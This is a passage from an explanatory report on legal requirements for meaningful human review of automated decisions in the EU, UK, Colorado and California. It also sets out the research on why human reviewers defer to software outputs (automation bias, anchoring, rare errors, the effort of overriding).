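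| Supermarket chain (deployer) | Assign competent, trained and supported overseers with authority (Article 26) | A recruiter who knows the jobs has hours set aside for checking, and can change the shortlist without asking her manager. |
| Supermarket chain | Monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | She notices that almost nobody over 50 reaches the shortlist. If the chain has reason to think the system presents a risk, it stops using it and tells the software company and the authorities. |
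| Supermarket chain | Inform the people affected | Applicants learn that the chain uses a high-risk system to help assess them. |
| Applicant | No duty, but a right to an explanation (Article 86) | She asks what part the ranking played in her rejection. |

In this example, nobody has to read the 380 CVs that did not make the shortlist. The recruiter must be able to reinstate any of those applicants, but she will look for a mistake only if she already suspects one.

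Article 86 requires the deployer to give the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions that deployers base on a high-risk system's output, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

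Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the applicant can invoke it even if a recruiter carefully read her CV. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the article's right to an explanation matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. Those will often be cases in which a person took part, so Article 86 fills much of the gap left when a clerk's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

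The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 does not oblige anyone to reconsider a decision. The applicant may learn that she came 212th because of a gap in her employment, and the supermarket chain can leave her ranking unchanged unless another law gives her a remedy.

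### Systems that only prepare or check human work

A provider can avoid these duties if its software plays only a minor part in the decision. Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists them: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or performs a preparatory task. One example of a procedural task, according to the law firm Freshfields, is turning unstructured data into structured data.

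Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception never applies to it. Software that copies dates and qualifications from CVs into a table probably qualifies for the exception. If it also scores each applicant's suitability, it is profiling them, and the provider cannot claim the exception by calling the score preparation for the recruiter's own assessment. Systems used in hiring and credit are usually meant to evaluate individuals, so this limit probably rules out the exception for most of them.

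Laux and Ruschemeier think a serious gap remains. They focus on the condition about patterns in decisions, which covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Automation bias can make people follow a system that is only supposed to support them, yet the conditions set no standard for the person's role. It is also unclear how anyone would prove that the software had no influence. Providers assess their own systems, and no authority checks the result before a system goes on sale.

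Even software that only tabulates applicants' qualifications can lead a recruiter to reject a qualified applicant, if it misses a foreign diploma and she trusts the table. Article 14 does not require the provider to warn her of automation bias, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems.

A provider that relies on the exception must still document its assessment and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the conditions narrowly and rule out the exception for part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. A provider should therefore not be able to exempt a ranking system by splitting it into parts that each look harmless.

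### Whether awareness reduces the bias

Laux and Ruschemeier warn of a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause on automation bias as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. But psychologists understand the bias mainly as a problem of attention, and its suspected causes include tiredness, heavy workloads, complex tasks and badly designed screens. A recruiter on her 200th application of the day may remember the manual's warning and still not notice that the system has misread a career break.

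Halving an overseer's workload might reduce automation bias much more than making her aware of it, but the clause's wording covers only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, since its opening paragraph requires oversight to be effective. This reading is sensible, but a provider can reply that legislators chose the words "remain aware" when they could have written "reduce".

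Efforts to reduce automation bias could also go too far. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred some human error to a shift of power towards machines. If so, providers might have a reason to design systems that encourage overseers to disagree with them too often. The extra mistakes would harm the employer and any applicant who loses a deserved interview because a recruiter wanted to show her independence.

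Whichever reading prevails, a breach will be hard to prove. A single bad decision is rarely enough to establish automation bias, and re-running an office's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or the time stamps in the logs. If a recruiter approved 300 rankings at four seconds each, an expert could infer that she had barely reviewed them without knowing what she was thinking.

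Experts would also have to say what the recruiter should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider promises that its system will select candidates from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system has failed the provider's test. Yet one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. The recruiter also has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. If the recruiter accepts the shortlist, it is hard to tell whether she deferred to the system or judged that it was right.

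### Oversight in an office the provider does not run

The Act's only explicit duty about automation bias falls on the provider, but the bias occurs when the deployer's staff use the system. A company that sells hiring software can improve the screen and the instructions, but the supermarket chain that uses it decides who reviews applications, how many each recruiter handles and whether recruiters answer for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. They think deployers plausibly also have a duty regarding awareness of the bias, because "competence" and "training" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, though the Act never states this duty directly.

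The Act does give the provider one way to influence how an employer carries out oversight. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so a provider could write that no recruiter should check more than 60 rankings a day, and a chain that demanded 300 would risk breaching that duty. The chain might answer that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its resources. The larger obstacle is probably commercial, because employers buy ranking software to save time, and a provider that insists on slow review may lose the sale to one that asks only for "appropriate" oversight in its manual.

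Much of the Act's vagueness is still defensible. Article 14 has to cover ranking software, border cameras and medical devices, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves accept that measures fixed in advance for every use could miss important parts of the context. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical. It argues that better systems are harder to supervise because users come to trust them and catch fewer failures, a problem that Article 14 does not address. But it also accepts that a law for all fields must be open to interpretation.

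Prescribing results would be harder still. If overseers had to catch 80% of wrong outputs, someone would have to decide which outputs are wrong, and in hiring the provider, the employer and a court may all disagree. It therefore makes sense for the Act to regulate the conditions of oversight, such as the system's design and the overseers' training. This defence is weaker for biometric matches, because whether the man at the gate is the man on the watchlist has a definite answer. An authority could measure how many false matches the reviewers catch, but Article 14 does not require anyone to do so.

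As a compromise, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best option, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose such a costly measure on every high-risk system. A checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper.

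### Dates, standards and guidelines

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect a few days earlier, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities.

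In the meantime, the Act's general duty on staff skills applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, and do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market before the starting date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the preamble extends this to further copies of the same type and model. If the software company launches its ranking system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, a supermarket chain could buy it in 2029 and have no duty to its applicants under the Act to oversee it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private employers have no such deadline. Software usually changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely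 on which updates count as significant.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the regulation did not postpone that part of the Act. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. An applicant who invoked it today would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

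Providers also lack detailed instructions. Under the Act, a provider is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Laux and Ruschemeier noted in early 2025 that the standards had not yet appeared, and the July 2026 regulation still described them as delayed.

The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026 but came out as a draft in May (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). They cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on compliance is to follow. The Commission later kept the consultation on the draft open until 23 July, ahead of formal adoption (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*).

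## How UK and US laws define real human involvement

EU law leaves regulators and courts to work out how much human involvement is enough. Newer laws in the UK, Colorado and California try to define more of this in their text. The UK requires the human's involvement to be "meaningful". Colorado presumes that a score influenced anyone who looked at it before deciding. California requires employers to find other support for a machine's output before using it against a worker, and it reserves some medical decisions for clinicians.

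### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In the EU, this test exists only in guidelines.

Parliament did not define "meaningful" human involvement. Article 22A names only one factor that must be considered, which is how far the decision was reached by profiling. If a bank clerk refuses everyone with a low credit score, the decision rests almost entirely on profiling, which counts against finding that the clerk was meaningfully involved. Article 22D also lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out the clerk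 who sees only a score, or to accept some lighter check as enough.

The same reform made solely automated decisions much easier to justify. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, an organisation no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a specific law, provided it offers the safeguards in Article 22C, which are much like the EU's and include human intervention on request. A British bank therefore gains less than a German one from having a clerk sign its refusals, because the signature lets it avoid little more than these safeguards. The reform probably weakens the incentive to fake a review, but only because organisations can now more easily make decisions without prior review.

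A bank that wanted to avoid Article 22C could give its clerk the whole file and a button to override the score, have her tick a box confirming that she considered each case, and assign her 300 cases a day. Her involvement would look meaningful in the bank's records.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed this kind of arrangement in a report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement or intervention. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. The word "intervention" matters because Article 22C gives people a right to human intervention without requiring it to be meaningful. On the committee's view, a bank could not satisfy that right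 by having a second clerk reread the same score.

Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on her view in the time available. The clerk with 300 cases would fail this test for lack of time, even if she met the committee's other requirements. The committee's report does not change the law, but a court or the regulator could draw on it when deciding what "meaningful" requires.

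### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions that a person makes with the help of software, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a decision outside the law. The bill, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and education. An organisation has duties under it when software "materially influences" such a decision, which means that the output is "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome. Software can affect the outcome by scoring, ranking or recommending.

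It is hard for an outsider to prove that a score influenced a decision. If a recruiter rejects an applicant who scored 41 out of 100, only she could know whether the score mattered, and even she may not be sure. The state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, would normally have to prove that it did.

The Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, reverse this. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes Rule 6.2, under which an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the software produced something like a rank, score or recommendation about the person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The Attorney General needs to show only those two facts. The employer then has to produce evidence that the output did not materially influence the decision.

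Under the rules, an employer can offer evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed "substantial information" other than the output, and had the reasonably necessary time, authority and expertise to do so. The employer can also point to decisions that went against the output, which are indirect evidence of willingness to disagree. Together, these kinds of evidence cover most of the five conditions of real review, including time.

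Rule 6.3 applies the test to a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. She is still subject to the presumption, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. A manager who looks only at a ranked list and hires the top name cannot rebut it.

The evidence in the first case shows that the manager did her own work, but not that the score had no effect. Suppose she interviews two finalists, finds them equally good, and hires the one who scored 81 over the one who scored 74. Her review was thorough, but the score still decided who got the job. Under the statute's definition, the software influenced the outcome, yet the Attorney General might well conclude from her notes that it did not.

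If software ranks 400 applicants and the manager carefully interviews the top 20, her notes don't cover the other 380. The statute counts "constraining" a decision as one way an output can affect it, so the employer should find it very hard to rebut the presumption for anyone whose application nobody opened.

Employers could also manufacture some of the evidence. A company could give recruiters a form with a box for "other information considered", or tell them to depart from the ranking in one case in fifty. Such departures would show disagreement with the ranking but not judgement. Notes written at the time about a particular candidate's work are harder to fake in bulk, and an investigator could compare them with the time the recruiter spent on each file.

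Business groups objected to how much the law covers. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that a "non-de minimis factor" is a far lower threshold than the one in California's privacy rules. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a person keeps full authority to decide. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, urged the state to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The statute expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions about material influence, which weakens that objection, although a court could still find that this presumption goes too far. CCIA's proposal would have let employers rely on the recruiter's formal authority, which even a recruiter who rubber-stamps decisions has.

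### What a rejected applicant gets in Colorado

An employer that does not rebut the presumption has not broken the law. Colorado does not ban solely automated decisions or require anyone to check an output before it takes effect. The employer must give notice that it uses the software, explain the software's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer "meaningful human review and reconsideration" on request. Some employers may find these duties cheaper than documenting every recruiter's reasoning, and their recruiters could then go on following the ranking.

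The main safeguard is therefore the review that follows a rejection. The statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who considers "relevant, available primary evidence" and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors. In hiring, the reviewer would have to examine the CV and any work samples instead of rereading the score. Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, the employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in it.

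An August draft of the rules went further and called for an independent reviewer who, "whenever feasible", was neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A junior recruiter with formal authority to overrule her own manager still has a good reason not to use it.

An employer could still conduct the review without reconsidering the rejection. A reviewer can open the CV, write two sentences about it and confirm the rejection, and nothing in the file would show whether she had simply followed the score. The job may also have gone to someone else by day 45, since the statute does not require the employer to keep it open. The employer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so large employers could argue that reviewing thousands of rejections would cost too much. The August draft proposed several factors for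 judging what is commercially reasonable. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft reversed the usual presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs.

The applicant can have wrong facts corrected, but the statute excludes "opinions, predictions, scores" from correction. If the software recorded a two-year career break that never happened, she can correct the dates. She cannot insist on a new score, although a reviewer who looks at the corrected dates should see that the old score is unreliable.

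Some sectors fall largely outside these duties. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except as employers. The act covers public benefits, but it places the duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes a contractor better than a welfare department.

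Enforcement is the weakest part of the act. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first budget year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The Attorney General has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw criticises as too vague for businesses to plan around. A court order also suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. Since a presumption helps only once a case is opened, it may rarely be of use for now.

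### California's rule on firing and discipline

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers a narrower set of decisions but requires a check before they take effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that if an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

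Suppose a warehouse system reports that a packer's scanner was idle for 90 minutes and recommends dismissal. If the system sends the dismissal itself, the employer has relied solely on it and broken the law. If a manager wants to dismiss the packer mainly because of the report, a reviewer must look for other evidence and might learn from a colleague that the scanner was broken. If the manager already had several complaints about the packer and the report only added to them, the employer can argue that it did not rely primarily on the system and so had no duty to look for other evidence.

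The boundary between the second and third cases matters most in practice. California has adopted roughly the "predominantly" test that the EU dropped from the draft GDPR, but an earlier version of the bill was broader. According to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, that version required "an independent investigation" whenever an employer used an output "to assist" in such a decision, so the manager with several complaints would have needed a reviewer too.

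Under the final law, employers in effect decide for themselves whether they must notify workers. An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the worker written notice after the decision, including a contact and the right to request a description of the data used. An employer that decides it relied on the system only partly sends no notice, and the worker may never learn that a system was used. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers about such systems in advance, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025, complaining that its notice requirements were unfocused.

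Corroboration also biases the review, because the reviewer is looking for supporting evidence. A manager's evaluation may appear to confirm that the packer is slow, but if the manager based it on the scanner data, the reviewer has only found the same number in another document. *No Robo Bosses Act* similarly criticises humans who check a machine's work against the machine's own figures. Its example is Amazon, whose lawyer told the US labour regulator in 2018 that a system automatically generated warnings and dismissals in a Baltimore warehouse. In response to press reports, Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. SB 947 would require more than the power to override, but a reviewer who gathers only records derived from the system could still comply with its wording.

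The penalty is up to $500 per violation. Workers cannot sue under the act, so only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. They would presumably have to prove that the employer relied mainly on the system. A careful investigation may cost a large employer more than $500.

### California's privacy rules

California's privacy agency has defined human involvement in rules that apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has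 authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If she does all this, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. If she doesn't, the business must tell people about the technology beforehand and explain on request how it used the output. It must also let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules contain exceptions, including one for some hiring systems that only assess ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate.

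This creates the same incentive as Article 22 of the GDPR. California's definition is far more specific, and the clerk who sees only a credit score fails it because she considers nothing else. But it has no requirement about time or willingness to disagree. A business could train its clerk to read the score, give her the application form as well, and allow her a minute to look at both. It would be debatable whether that counts as "analysis", and the rules have no presumption like Colorado's to help the agency show that it doesn't.

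### Denials that only a clinician may make

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to state-regulated health insurers that use software to check whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

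This wording avoids any argument about how much the software influenced the decision. It also bans software, however accurate, from refusing treatment, where a mistake would hurt the patient. The required qualifications are easy to check because a licence is a public record.

A doctor's licence proves that she is competent, but she can still rubber-stamp a denial without opening the patient's records. An insurer could show her the software's proposed denial with the records one click away, and pay her to clear a queue of hundreds. The law requires her to consider the records but sets no minimum time. Journalists had already reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing denials in bulk.

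Patients have a stronger remedy than rejected job applicants. Under older California law, they can appeal a denial on medical grounds through an independent medical review, in which outside clinicians can make a decision that binds the insurer. The review can correct the result even if nobody can prove how the first doctor reached it. It does not help people in self-funded employer health plans, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules.

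### The same review under different laws

Suppose a recruiter spends three minutes on a CV and a score of 41, then rejects the applicant. In the UK, the employer would have to persuade the regulator or a court that those three minutes amounted to meaningful involvement. In California, if the hiring exception in the state's privacy rules doesn't already cover its system, the employer has a good argument that she analysed the score and the CV. Colorado law presumes that the score mattered, so the employer would need evidence that three minutes were enough for her to review the application independently. SB 947 does not apply because the employer has not disciplined or dismissed a worker.

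Colorado's presumption deals best with the problem of proof because it puts the burden on the party that holds the records. But the duties it triggers are light, and SB 1120 and SB 947 do more to ensure that a person reviews the software's output before it can cause harm. None of these laws requires an organisation to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch.

| Law | Trigger | What the human must do | Who must prove it | Remedy |
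|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part, or intervene on request | Mainly the organisation, under its general duty to demonstrate compliance | Human intervention, complaint to the regulator, court claim |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Review primary evidence on request, without defaulting to the output | Employer, once it has seen a score | Review where commercially reasonable; Attorney General only |
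| California, SB 947 | Employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output before the employer uses it | Presumably the state | Notice to the worker; up to $500 per violation; no private suits |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision without human involvement | Understand and analyse the output and other information, with authority to change the result | No special presumption | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions; state enforcement |
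| California, SB 1120 | Insurer's software assesses medical necessity | Decide as a qualified clinician, using the patient's history and circumstances | No special presumption | Independent medical review; state regulators |

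## Why reviewers defer to a machine's output

People often go along with software even when they have the file, the training and the authority to disagree, so it would be worth counting the wrong outputs that reviewers catch. The AI Act calls this tendency automation bias. Psychologists first studied it in aviation in the 1990s, and they also use the term for missing what the system did not flag. Automation bias has several causes, and reviewers also defer for reasons that have more to do with their employer than with their psychology.

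### Errors of commission and omission

A clerk makes an error of commission when she approves the software's wrong refusal although the file contradicts it, and an error of omission when she overlooks a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) looked for both kinds of error by comparing people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

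Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times over eight trials. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were.

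The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. The students followed the bad advice 3.92 times out of six on average, and only one student never followed it.

They followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so a high opinion of it doesn't explain their deference. On average, they guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time.

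Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. But students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. An organisation could therefore introduce such a system, see its total errors fall, and not notice that its staff had become much worse at catching the errors that remained. Those remaining errors are the ones a legal mandate for human review is meant to address.

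### A number seen first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Psychologists use the "weight of advice" to measure how far a person's estimate moves toward the advice they receive. It equals (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. If a doctor's own estimate is 20, the software's is 40 and she settles on 30, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own estimate, and 1 would mean she adopted the software's.

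Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of these second estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44.

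Giving the AI nearly half the weight can be reasonable. Averaging two estimates is the best policy if they are independent and equally good, and the AI did make the staff more accurate overall. But it also pulled them towards its figure when it was wrong, although less strongly than when it was right.

Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each answer met the 25% minimum of tumour cells that one common DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 assessments, someone who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of that threshold, matching the AI. In 29, someone who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side with the AI's help. They report the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That probably understates the problem, since the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so a few of the 38 answers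 may have been close to the threshold and changed anyway.

The order in which people see information also matters. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated a quantity using background information and saw an anchoring number either before or after that information. If the true answer were 100 and the anchor 50, the average result would correspond to an estimate of about 76 when the anchor came first and 84 when it came later. The experiment tested anchoring in general, not the review of a machine's output. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports a similar pattern with AI advice. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the recommendation before forming a view.

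An early label can also shape the evidence a reviewer later collects. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided how much of a drug to give patients, some of whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Most physicians gave the misclassified patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Something similar could happen in a benefits office. If an official searches flagged claimants' files more thoroughly than others, she will find more discrepancies in them, and the flags will look justified.

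### Attention under load

The students with the joystick may have missed so much partly because they were busy. In a 2010 review of the research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both kinds of error largely to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from whatever a machine seems to be handling to the tasks that nobody else will do. This is sensible while the machine works, but when it fails, the person may not look at the contrary evidence, or may look without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

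The pathology experiment tested one form of load by putting a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Under the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts abandoned correct judgements after seeing the AI's figure 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their new answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. Both sets of cases are small, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that the pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a clock on the screen.

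People defer even when they have only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as independent verification gets harder, and that adding an explanation to the output does not reliably help. A bank clerk can compare two addresses in a few seconds but cannot recalculate a probability of default from hundreds of variables, so she can catch a wrong score caused by a bad address much more easily than one caused by a bad model.

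### Errors that are rare

Reviewers also tend to miss errors because there are few of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a signal detection task. The overseer has uncertain evidence about whether something is wrong and must decide how much suspicion justifies acting. When problems are rare, people come to require more evidence before they report one.

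In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for tools among other objects missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare. They missed 7% when half of the images contained a tool and 30% when one image in 100 did. Some of these misses probably come from haste, since searchers who can take back their last answer correct many of them.

The effect is larger when the target is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

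Professionals at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening workload, where cancer is rare, over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

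Adding more reviewers does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous images. A majority vote of seven students on each image missed a larger share.

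If everyone has the same chance p of recognising a cancerous cell and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority of three gets it right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is higher than p if p is above one half and lower if p is below. With p at 48.9%, three students together would be right 48.4% of the time, and larger groups would do worse. Voting helps when each person is right more than half the time, and people can fall below that level when cancerous cells are rare. A rule like the one in the AI Act for biometric matches is safer in this respect, because either reviewer can stop a match by refusing to confirm it.

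These experiments did not involve software, so applying them to the review of automated decisions is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. A reviewer checking the lending software that gets 20 of 1,000 applications wrong encounters one error in every 50 files, and with a better system she would encounter one in 500. As the software improves, each remaining error probably becomes harder for a person to catch, even if she is no more tired or trusting than before.

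### The effort of disagreeing

Disagreeing with software takes more work than agreeing, which usually takes one click. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger trial cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, measured the effect of this difference in effort. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures presented as an AI system's extractions from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

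Each participant saw ten tables, each with one figure to accept or reject. The researchers varied three things at random:

- Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

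Participants who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, which is the result the paper's abstract emphasises. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. There was no difference in accuracy once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures, whether the figures were right or wrong.

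Discouraging overrides can look like an improvement when the software is rarely wrong. Suppose a bank's software gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and the reviewer catches 14 of them but wrongly changes 98 of the 980 right ones. The bank then requires a form for every override, after which she catches 12 and wrongly changes 78. Total mistakes fall from 104 to 86, but the number of people left with a wrong decision by the software rises from six to eight. Whether that is a good trade depends on how each kind of mistake affects the person concerned, which an accuracy figure does not measure.

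The other two manipulations had no clear effect. Participants who began with three wrong figures were no more careful afterwards, and the bonus did not make people more accurate. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small. Participants' knowledge mattered much more. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules.

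About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and the sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by contrast, the wrong classification influenced most physicians whatever they thought of AI. Scepticism may be easier to act on when the right answer is in a table on the same screen.

### What expertise and training change

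The best-known result on experience comes from a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

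| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

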